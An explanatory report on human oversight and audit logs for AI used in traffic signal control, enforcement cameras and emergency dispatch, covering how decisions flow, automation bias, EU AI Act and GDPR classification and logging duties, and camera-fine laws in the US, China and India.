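# Human oversight and audit logs for AI that controls traffic signals, enforcement cameras and emergency dispatch

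## How an AI output becomes a green light, a fine or a dispatched ambulance

Software now makes part of the decision in traffic signal control, camera enforcement and emergency dispatch. It sets how long a light stays green, picks out photographs of drivers who seem to be holding a phone, and suggests how urgent an emergency call is. Laws and contracts tend to require human oversight, meaning that a person can review or stop the system, and an audit log, meaning a record of what the system did.

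The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Much depends on what the software outputs, who receives it, and whether seconds or days pass before something happens on the street.

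### From detector to lamp

At a junction, the chain starts with a detector. The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s national standard for US road signs and signals, defines this as a device for determining the presence or passage of motor vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians. It is usually a wire loop in the pavement, an overhead camera or a radar unit, with a push-button for people on foot, according to MARC (2023), the regional planning council for greater Kansas City. The detector sends data to the signal controller, a small rugged computer in a roadside cabinet that works out right of way and switches the lights.

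Under pre-timed signal control, every interval has a fixed length. Under actuated control, according to FHWA, detector input and the controller's settings determine how long each phase lasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes how two widely deployed adaptive systems, SCATS and SCOOT, use traffic models and detector data to keep adjusting the length of the whole cycle, each approach's share of green and the stagger between neighbouring junctions. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a timing policy by trial and error, often beats fixed timings in research. The same paper lists several problems that still hinder its use on real streets, so for now "AI" at a working junction mostly means an optimiser.

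Surtrac is a traffic signal control system developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Optimizing for Everyone using Cooperative Adaptive Control* (Barlow and Kennett, 2019) describes it from the seller's side, as Barlow works for the company that markets it. A computer in the cabinet groups approaching vehicles into "jobs", each with a vehicle count, an arrival time and a departure time, then searches for the order of jobs that gives the least total delay within basic timing and safety constraints. Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, which they use in their own planning. The computer repeats the calculation every second. In most installations, it sends the resulting commands over a standard protocol to the signal controller, which switches the lights.

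A filter can check a command before the signal changes. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) proposes having a language model comment on the action a predictive controller suggests, without allowing the model's recommendation to be executed directly. A safety filter takes the suggested action, the recommendation and a set of constraints, and outputs the action the junction will carry out. If the model recommends a green longer than the permitted maximum, the filter shortens it. If a pedestrian has pressed the button, the filter blocks any phase skip that would violate the crossing requirements.

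The last stage is the conflict monitor, a separate piece of hardware that checks for conflicting greens and improper voltages. When it detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and, as MARC describes, puts every signal head into flashing mode. It is a check on the AI only in a narrow sense. A legal green that lasts far too long on the wrong road will not trip it, because nothing about that green is electrically or logically improper.

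### From photograph to fine

Camera enforcement involves far more people. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), which audits the Australian state's government, describes one such process in detail. Trailer-mounted cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and image-recognition software from a contractor, Jenoptik, scans the pictures for phones and unworn seatbelts. If the software finds no apparent offence, it deletes the image.

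If it does find one, a Jenoptik employee makes a first check. A team leader then confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the trailer was in the right place. Two employees judge the image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides, and if the reviewers are unsure, the image goes to Victoria Police. The police adjudicate, deciding whether the image shows an offence and whether to issue a fine. A driver can contest the fine in court, where the police bear the cost and risk of the case, which VAGO considers an incentive to get the decision right.

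Queensland's process is shorter. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), a person at the outside vendor reviews each possible offence that the software passes on, and the state's revenue office reviews it again before any notice goes out.

### From call to vehicle

Emergency centres divide their work differently, but a common sequence begins with a call-taker asking where the caller is and what has happened. Software processes the speech or the typed answers and proposes a classification, such as suspected cardiac arrest, and a priority. A dispatcher, who may also be the call-taker, then chooses and sends a vehicle. When calls outnumber free ambulances, the priority determines which callers wait.

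The vehicle may then request green lights along its route, which traffic engineers call preemption. MARC describes fire engines, ambulances and sometimes police cars that can override normal signal operation and get a green at once, with red for conflicting traffic. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports one arrangement in which a radio unit aboard the vehicle triggers the change, while a fixed minimum green protects pedestrians who are halfway across. A mistaken priority in the call centre can therefore change the lights at a junction where nobody has heard the call.

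### How long a person has

A person can oversee these chains in two basic ways. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Agencies can require approval beforehand only when the action can wait for it.

AI signal control runs too fast for a person to approve each schedule. Surtrac produces a new schedule every second, which comes to 3,600 an hour at a single junction and 180,000 an hour across the 50 junctions it ran in Pittsburgh in 2019. Most of those schedules presumably leave the lights unchanged, but a person who took five seconds to approve one would be approving a schedule that the system had already replaced. Slowing the system to human speed would lose the quick response that the city bought it for.

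At an adaptive junction, the person is on the loop at best, and engineers exercise much of the real control earlier, when they set the minimum and maximum green times. During operation, staff in a traffic management centre can watch cameras and order a different plan after a crash, but they cannot check each decision. The EDPS recalls an argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that fits a traffic control room fairly well. She argued that an operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

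The pace of the decision matters here, not the fact that it concerns traffic lights. If software proposes a new pre-timed plan for next month, an engineer can study it for a week and refuse it, so a human is in the loop.

A fine is issued after the offence is over, so nothing on the road depends on a quick decision. Victoria's contract gives Jenoptik 10 business days to send verified images to the police, according to VAGO. That is enough time for approval before action, which both Australian programmes have. But a reviewer with a long queue may still spend only a few seconds on each image. The EDPS points out that similar-looking tasks need different amounts of time: confirming that a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether that person is committing an offence.

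Dispatch falls in between, with minutes at most for human review and often less. A dispatcher can confirm a priority before a vehicle leaves, but this delays help for the patient. A centre could instead let the software send the first vehicle and have the dispatcher recall it if necessary. The dispatcher would then be "on the loop", supervising the software, rather than "in the loop", approving each decision. Which is better depends on how often the software is wrong and whether it tends to rate calls as too urgent or not urgent enough, which a centre can know only by measuring it.

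Time also affects the quality of the review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer sees a phone because the software flagged a driver who is holding a wallet. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, as when a call-taker stops listening for a cardiac arrest because the software has not raised one. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which summarises the medical evidence, reports that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make the bias more likely, and that safeguards can reduce it but not reliably remove it.

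By the EDPS's argument, a camera enforcement decision is in effect automated if reviewers accept the flag mainly because the software raised it, however many people handled it. To review a flag meaningfully, a person needs the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and an approval button alone does not provide these.

### What a decision log is for

A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, which version ran, what it proposed, who approved or overrode the proposal, and what happened next. Decision logs have at least four purposes that require different contents, although agencies often speak of "the log" as if one file could serve them all.

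One use of audit logs is finding faults. If a crossing skipped its pedestrian phase at 8:14 this morning, the engineer investigating needs records of the button press, the optimiser's command, the controller's response and the software version, all timestamped by synchronised clocks. She has little use for the names of the staff on duty.

To assign responsibility, the log has to show who approved or overrode the output and when. It should also preserve what that person had on the screen. Otherwise investigators will tend to blame whoever clicked last, even if the display hid the problem. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for decision logs as a means of accountability. It also calls for organisations to respond to failures by reviewing the whole system rather than finding a scapegoat.

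A person who wants to contest a decision needs the evidence from their own case, because the cameras' average accuracy does not show whether they were right in that case. For a driver accused of using a phone, the evidence is mainly the image, with its time and place. For a driver accused of speeding, it may include the raw measurement data, the individual sensor readings from which the device computed the speed.

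The remaining purpose is to measure error rates, which requires many cases, including those in which nothing happened. The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a sample of the log at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Negative outcomes are easy to skip because nobody complains about them. A small invented example shows what an audit misses without them.

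### Wrong flags and missed offences

Imagine a camera that photographs 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 are holding a phone. The software flags 150 images.

| | Software flags the image | Software does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is holding a phone | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| Driver is not holding a phone | 70 (false positives) | 9,830 |

A false positive is a flagged image that shows no offence, and a false negative is an offence that the system missed. Now suppose the reviewers make no mistakes. They reject 70 of the 150 flagged images and issue fines for the other 80. No innocent person is fined, and the log shows that a little over half of the flags were correct.

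Now suppose that 200 drivers are holding phones instead of 100, and the software again flags 150 images, 80 correctly and 70 wrongly. It now misses 120 offences instead of 20, so it catches 40% of offenders instead of 80%. The reviewers' file still shows 150 images, 70 rejections and 80 fines. Reviewers cannot detect this change from the flagged images, however carefully they check them, because the 100 additional missed offences are among the 9,850 images that no reviewer opened.

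A random sample of those unflagged images would expose it. A 10 per cent sample would be 985 images, with about 2 missed offences in the first case and about 12 in the second. Someone has to draw the sample before the images are deleted. VAGO reports that Victoria's regulations require any image the software rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, but allow up to six months for images that the agencies need for monitoring. Deletion protects the privacy of drivers who have done nothing wrong, but it also destroys the evidence of false negatives unless the agency uses the monitoring exception. The responsible department has a procedure for retrieving images from the cameras to test the software's accuracy.

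Emergency dispatch has the same problem, with more serious consequences. If a centre rechecks only the calls its software ranked as urgent, it will find ambulances sent unnecessarily but miss heart attacks ranked as low priority. To find those, it would have to compare low-priority calls with later hospital diagnoses.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on oversight and logging comes from very different kinds of sources. Statutes and technical specifications set out what an agency or a device must do, not whether anyone complies. Court rulings show what judges accepted, but only in disputes that reached court. Experiments can isolate a cause such as time pressure, though the participants often face no real consequences. Field deployments involve real traffic, but the figures often come from the vendor. Auditors can open files that outsiders never see, but only for the programmes they choose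 to examine. A failure investigation can explain a single event in great detail, but not how common such events are.

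## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight and logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. If a system is not high-risk, neither has to build in a stop control or keep a log under these rules, so the first step in assessing traffic AI is to classify it. EU data protection law applies separately to software that processes personal data, and it matters more than the AI Act for camera fines.

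Annex III of the Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. Point 2 includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, or that dispatch or prioritise emergency services. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the list.

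That reading is not legally binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion part of the same draft, notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

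### When software that changes the lights is high-risk

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a safety component of critical infrastructure as a system that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Traffic control fits this description awkwardly because an adaptive signal system, unlike a fire alarm, exists mainly to cut delay, although it also affects safety.

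The European Commission's draft nonetheless lists AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk, on the ground that it limits possible harm to people and vehicles. The draft also lists a control system that exchanges data with road users and gives some of them priority, citing the risk that a malfunction could cause problems such as gridlock, obstructed ambulances and crashes at busy junctions. It excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, on its AI Act help site, repeats these examples.

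The Commission excludes flow analytics partly because traffic systems can function without it. That reason is hardly decisive, because Recital 55 treats this as a mark of a safety component. The draft also classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, comparing it to an emergency button because nobody needs it to manage the bridge. A better test is whether the software triggers a change. This distinguishes Surtrac, which commands the signal controller, from a dashboard that shows an engineer where the queues are.

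Seven weeks after the draft appeared, EU legislators amended the definition it interprets through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the old definition risked extending the high-risk class too far. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation and service efficiency. Under the next paragraph, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

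Surtrac aims to minimise delay, so judged by purpose alone, an optimiser of that kind looks excluded from the high-risk category. A vendor that also advertises fewer crashes would weaken its case for exclusion. Under the draft, as Legal 500 notes, a restriction in the terms of use does not help a provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses. Classification then depends on whether a failure of the optimiser endangers anyone.

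A provider could argue that it does not, because of the hardware around it. The signal controller enforces minimum greens, the conflict monitor detects conflicting greens, and a junction can run a fixed plan if the optimiser crashes. The Commission accepts that a backup system able to prevent the harm should count in the assessment. But these devices can still allow a green that is legal but too long, which can trap an ambulance in the queue on the other road. The Commission describes a similar harm for the priority system.

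For ordinary products, the Commission applies the failure route firmly. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is high-risk whatever its provider calls it, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, and the same reasoning applies to software that times lift doors. Timing a green light seems closer to timing a lift door than to drawing a dashboard. But for critical infrastructure, the draft covers only systems that perform one of six safety functions, so the failure route can rarely apply. The amended article takes precedence over any guideline, so the Commission may have to rewrite that passage. The traffic-light example could probably stay, though for a different reason from the one the Commission gave.

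The draft also limits the high-risk category by operator, which may exclude more systems than the definition does. In the Commission's interpretation, traffic AI is high-risk only if a member state has identified the road authority or operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The list of services behind that directive excludes traffic management where it is a non-essential part of a public body's general activity. A town council that runs forty sets of traffic lights alongside schools and parks could well be excluded, even if it uses the same software as a national road agency that is covered. Residents may be unable to find out whether their operator is covered, because operators do not have to disclose their status, even to their suppliers.

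This restriction is disputable. Point 2 refers to "critical" digital infrastructure but mentions road traffic without that adjective. However, the whole point is headed "Critical infrastructure", a term the Act defines by reference to the 2022 directive.

### Whether an engineer's approval changes the class

Human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which a human reviewer cannot change, and that human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. If an approval button were enough to avoid the classification, providers would add one, and automation bias would make many of the approvals worthless.

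An optimiser that commands the signal controller directly falls within the Commission's in-scope example if the operator is a critical entity. Another optimiser might work overnight and only propose a new timing plan, which an engineer has a week to accept or refuse. Under the Commission's rule, the engineer's review cannot remove this software from the class. Yet the software also resembles the excluded analytics, because it triggers no change by itself.

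The answer probably depends on what the provider built. If the software produces a report and the engineer enters the timings herself, it informs her decision but does not control the lights. If it loads the plan into fifty controllers as soon as she presses a button, its purpose is to change the lights, even though she must approve the plan first. That distinction is defensible, but it can depend on a single feature of the interface, and the engineer may review the plan equally well in both cases.

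The Commission's examples from the electricity grid do not help much, because a lawyer advising a city on the overnight optimiser could cite them for either conclusion. The Commission treats AI as in scope if it detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, but leaves out AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, reasoning that this merely enriches the operator's decision.

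Article 6(3) provides a separate exemption, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can exempt an Annex III system if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects deviations from past decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, and must document it and register the system. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people.

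The overnight optimiser is unlikely to qualify for the exemption because it proposes a timing plan, and under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive role and is not preparatory. A tool that checks the engineer's own finished plan has a better chance, because the Commission treats flagging errors in finished human work as quality assurance. For example, the tool could flag a pedestrian interval that contradicts her stated crossing time. It would lose the exemption if it replaced her plan with a substantially different one.

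### Emergency calls and dispatch

Point 5(d) is simpler because it covers dispatch software based on its use alone, whether or not the software is a safety component or the ambulance service is a critical entity. The Commission suggests reading "emergency calls" to include text messages and video.

Its examples of high-risk systems include tools that support human decisions. One is software that classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, and assigns their urgency. Another is an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while the call-taker talks, even though the call-taker keeps the decision. A third is a system that sorts calls still waiting in a queue, where the AI may determine who speaks to a human first.

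A transcription tool is not high-risk, even if it picks out relevant keywords from a panicked caller's speech, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. This distinction seems thin, since the high-risk assistant also detects keywords, and a transcript that highlights "not breathing" influences a call-taker almost as strongly as a red label would. But providers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product in two. The Commission treats several AI components that together shape an individual decision as one system, so a transcriber that feeds a classifier is also high-risk.

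Forecasting software is high-risk only if its provider intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. That includes a model that automatically dispatches crews to a wildfire, but not one that only predicts how the fire will spread. The Commission would apply the filter to a tool that interprets flood or fire risk in advance and helps planners position crews, if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. Here the human role matters because it helps to show that the software's task was preparatory.

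Some triage software is also a medical device. It may then be high-risk through the Act's product-safety route, which has a later starting date.

### Cameras that detect phones, seatbelts and speed

Enforcement cameras appear to fall outside the high-risk class. The relevant entries are point 1, on biometrics, and point 6, on law enforcement. Point 6 covers five uses: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during criminal investigations.

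In the draft, the European Commission places AI that checks for breaches of road safety rules outside both points. Its examples are speeding, running red lights, riding a motorbike without a helmet and using a smartphone while driving. They do not include seatbelts, but it is hard to see why a missing seatbelt would be treated differently from a missing helmet. Number-plate readers also fall outside both points because they identify vehicles, not people.

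This remains unsettled because the guidelines are a draft and a court could disagree with their reasoning. The Commission excludes administrative offences from point 6, but acknowledges that a national label is not conclusive, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Judges consider the label, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A punitive or deterrent purpose, which speeding fines have, points towards a criminal offence. Even if speeding were found to be criminal, the camera would be high-risk only if its software performed one of the five listed uses.

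Some added functions would change the answer. Software that checks whether a camera image has been manipulated evaluates the reliability of evidence, so police use of it in a criminal case falls under point 6. A camera that recognised drivers' faces could fall under point 1. The draft's discussion of enforcement cameras does not deal with point 2 either. A camera that spots a driver about to run a red light and changes the lights to hold back cross traffic would be a safety component in the most natural sense, because its purpose would be to prevent a crash.

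The AI Act therefore attaches fewer duties to software that selects people for punishment than to software that adjusts traffic lights. One defence is that a driver can contest a wrong fine and recover the money, while no appeal can help a patient whose ambulance came too late. This assumes that drivers can see the evidence and get a real review, which the Act does not guarantee for systems outside the high-risk class.

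### What the overseer must be able to do

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
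- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action in advance. The Act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Having a human on the loop can therefore satisfy Article 14 at an adaptive junction. An operator who can see that the optimiser is giving a side road too little green time, and can switch the junction to a fixed plan, has most of the listed abilities.

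The safe state depends on the equipment. At a junction, switching to a fixed signal plan is usually a better way to halt the optimiser than switching to flashing lights, which leave drivers to work out priority themselves. In a call centre, call-takers return to their ordinary questions and protocols when the software is halted. They can do this only if they still know them, so meeting the duty depends as much on training as on the stop button.

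Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a city or ambulance service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. The article does not mention how much time overseers need. Assigning oversight to a dispatcher with full authority but only eight seconds per call might therefore satisfy the wording, even if the dispatcher could not reach a different result from the software in that time. However, a regulator could treat adequate staffing as part of the "support".

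### What the log must record, and for how long

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it during use.

Logs kept for these purposes are useful to an engineer looking for a fault, and they may help someone measure error rates. They are less useful for assigning responsibility or helping a person contest a decision. Article 12 does not expressly require a dispatch system to record which call-taker rejected a suggested priority, or what was on the screen at the time. The same article does require such detail for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input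 that produced a match and the people who verified it. It leaves the contents of traffic and dispatch logs largely to technical standards.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Six months is enough to investigate a recent failure at a junction, but a family that learns a year after a heart attack that software gave the emergency call a low priority may find that the log no longer exists, unless the ambulance service chose a longer period or national rules on medical records required one.

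Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control". If a city's optimiser runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only detailed log, and the city's duty to keep records covers very little. The city can solve this with a contract that gives it the right to access and export the log.

Legislators also gave road traffic lighter treatment than emergency calls in three places.

| Duty or right | AI that adjusts traffic lights (point 2) | AI that ranks emergency calls (point 5(d)) |
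|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the impact on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | No duty | Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out |
| Registration (Article 49) | National register | EU database |
| Right of an affected person to an explanation (Article 86) | No right under this article | Applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

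The exception from Article 86 makes some sense for traffic lights, since a signal plan is seldom a decision about one identifiable person. The exception from Article 27 is harder to justify, because an optimiser that minimises total vehicle delay can make pedestrians wait longer, and this may affect older or disabled people more. An assessment before installation would be an inexpensive way to identify these effects.

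For emergency calls, the explanation required by Article 86 must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An ambulance service could hardly provide this without a log of both the software's suggestion and what the call-taker did with it. This gives the service a practical reason to record details that Article 12 does not mention.

### When the duties begin

None of the duties for Annex III systems applies yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, their start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities for the postponement. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management,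 and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs an adaptive system in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before Articles 12 and 14 apply. Those articles might never apply to a private operator's unchanged system, unless it counts as intended for public authorities.

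Traffic software receives frequent updates, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing a hand-written optimiser with a learned one surely counts, while correcting a map of the junction surely does not. Retraining the same model on new traffic data is harder to classify.

### Automated fines and data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fine has legal effects. In guidelines from 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, said that a speeding fine imposed purely on camera evidence is an automated decision. It said the decision becomes one based on profiling if the authority monitors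 a person's driving habits over time and sets the amount accordingly.

Under one exception to this right, a member state can authorise automated decisions by law if that law contains suitable safeguards for the person's rights and interests. The GDPR therefore does not require a human to examine every speeding photograph. Without such a law, an authority's decision must not be solely automated.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, an authority that relies on human reviewers must give them more than a token role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Commission takes a similar view in its draft on the AI Act, but only for software that detects departures from past decisions. Proper review of that software's flags means looking again at the material behind the original assessment, and the software must supply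 information about a discrepancy as well as flag it. For a camera that detects drivers using phones, reviewers would need a clear image, because seeing only a cropped picture labelled "phone, 97%" gives them little basis for disagreeing. They would also need a realistic number of images per shift and no penalty for rejecting flags.

A "decision" can also occur before the final step. In a credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it.

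Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies to traffic lights, because changing a signal for everyone on a road is not a decision about a particular person. But if a dispatch centre let software rank calls and send vehicles by itself while a dispatcher watched, a low rank that no human decided could significantly affect the caller. The centre would need a legal basis for this, and for health data the GDPR allows only explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. Someone reporting a cardiac arrest cannot realistically give explicit consent, so in practice a service that wants its dispatchers only to supervise the software needs legislation first.

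When police or prosecutors process data to detect or prosecute criminal offences, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. A driver caught by a police camera may have a clearer right to human review than one fined by a road agency under a national law, because the GDPR gives lawmakers more choice over the safeguards in such laws.

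The directive also has a logging rule, which the GDPR lacks. Under Article 25, automated processing systems must log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data and who received it. Authorities may use these logs only to check that processing was lawful, for self-monitoring, for data security and in criminal proceedings.

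The log required by Article 25 of the directive would expose an officer who looked up a neighbour's number plate. But a fully compliant log might still not show why a driver was fined, because Article 25 does not require it to include the software version, the software's confidence in the flag or the reviewer's reasons.

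## What laws outside the European Union require

The strictest part of the EU's AI Act does not seem to cover enforcement cameras, but legislators elsewhere have written detailed laws for them. In Virginia, New York City and California's pilot cities, a public employee must approve each fine. Chinese authorities must review a camera record before using it as evidence. India's national rules mainly require a state authority to certify the device every year.

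These laws are all binding but barely mention AI. They regulate equipment that records traffic offences, including both radars that measure a car's speed and software that judges whether a driver stopped at a stop sign. The difference matters for oversight because a laboratory can check a speed reading against a reference instrument but cannot calibrate a judgment about a photograph in the same way.

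### Who approves a fine

Police in Virginia may use cameras in places such as school crossing zones and highway work zones to catch speeding and violations at stop signs and pedestrian crossings. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of photo speed monitoring devices, pedestrian crossing violation monitoring systems*, a serving or retired officer inspects the images and swears to a certificate. The certificate is prima facie evidence, so a court accepts the facts in it unless the driver produces evidence against them. The fine is at most $100.

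From 1 July 2027, Chapter 963 of the Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Acts of Assembly* (2026) also lets technicians and special conservators of the peace, who hold limited police powers, sign. They must work for a local government and complete a state-approved training course, which the state must have ready by 1 January 2027.

The online Code of Virginia, as it stood in August 2026, appears to reverse the dates for this change in one subsection. That subsection lets technicians certify until July 2027 and only officers afterwards, while a later subsection has the order that the legislature enacted. A city that followed the wrong subsection would risk losing its cases, because a court must dismiss any summons that does not comply with the section.

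New York City's speed cameras operate under a state law, the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply* (2025). A technician employed by the city, who need not be a police officer, swears to the certificate. The vehicle's owner pays up to $50 if the car exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) allows six cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, to run speed cameras until 2032. The city must keep the final decision over all enforcement, and a city employee must issue each notice. A private company may process the notice afterwards, but it cannot be affiliated with the camera's supplier. The city may pay this company per notice, but not the supplier. This distinction seems sensible, because a supplier paid per notice would profit from a camera that flags too many drivers, while the processor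 starts work only after the employee has decided. The Legislature's *AB289* (2025) provides for similar notices, reviews and appeals if the state sets up speed cameras in highway work zones.

The requirements above do not settle how much sorting a vendor may do before a public employee sees an enforcement camera image, an issue that has been litigated in Florida.

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law requires an authority to review what its monitoring equipment has recorded (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty*, China Daily, 2021). The authority cannot use a record as evidence for a penalty if it has not reviewed the record or if the record fails the review. The article assigns the review to an "administrative organ" and does not mention a person, so on its own it might let an authority argue that a second piece of software had done the review. Article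 42 makes that argument harder because it requires at least two qualified officers to carry out a penalty unless another law provides otherwise.

India's Rule 167A, added in 2021 and reproduced in Commercial Law Publishers' *The Central Motor Vehicles Rules, 1989*, lets officials use footage to issue a challan, or traffic ticket, if the footage carries an electronic stamp of the place, date and time. The offences listed in that edition include speeding, using a handheld phone, driving without a seatbelt and failing to let an emergency vehicle pass. The provisions on devices and footage do not assign anyone to check the footage first. Police may well check it anyway, but those provisions would not stop a state from letting software issue the challan.

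### What the reviewer has to check

A certificate shows that someone swore to it after inspecting the images, but not how carefully they looked. None of the three American laws sets a minimum time per image, a maximum number of images per shift or a level of doubt at which the reviewer must reject the case.

New York's law is the clearest case of requiring human review without setting a standard for it. It requires a technician's certificate "based upon inspection" of the images but gives the technician no criteria. The law does require at least two images to show the rear of the vehicle and the same stationary object nearby, with a date and time stamp, which lets a technician or the owner roughly check the speed.

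If a car moves 8 metres past a lamp post between two images taken half a second apart, it is travelling at 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph, which is enough for a fine where the limit is 25 mph. If it moves only 7 metres, its speed is about 31 mph and no fine is due. Few people can judge a metre reliably from a photograph, so checking the images by eye would expose a badly faulty reading but not a marginal one.

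Virginia gives its reviewers some specific facts to establish. In a school crossing zone, a speed certificate is not prima facie evidence unless the images or other documents confirm that the school-zone sign was in position or flashing. In a highway work zone, the camera's operator must separately swear that workers were present. These conditions give the reviewer a reason to reject a case even when the camera measured the speed correctly. The Code of Virginia has no equivalent test for whether a car actually stopped at a stop sign, although the reviewer's own judgment matters most in those cases.

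California requires each city to write uniform guidelines for screening images and issuing notices, and lets the city set the standard. The guidelines could limit how many images a reviewer screens per shift or require a second opinion on doubtful ones, but a city could also comply with brief, general guidelines.

In China, enforcement cameras must record violations in an "authentic, clear, complete and accurate manner", and the authority reviews each record against that requirement. A blurred image therefore cannot support a penalty, even if the software reported high confidence. The law sets this standard for the image but does not specify how long the reviewer must examine it or what expertise they need. Under Article 45, the authority must also hear the driver's defence and re-examine the evidence, and it may not increase the penalty because the driver objected.

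Training rules in New York and California do not cover the person who approves the fine. New York requires training for the operators who set up and test the cameras, but not for the technician who certifies the violations. California requires none for the employee who issues the notice, but it requires at least 20 hours for the independent examiners who hear appeals, and up to 12 hours of relevant experience can count towards that total. Virginia, by contrast, has a new course for the person who approves the fine, mainly because the state is opening the job to people who are not police officers.

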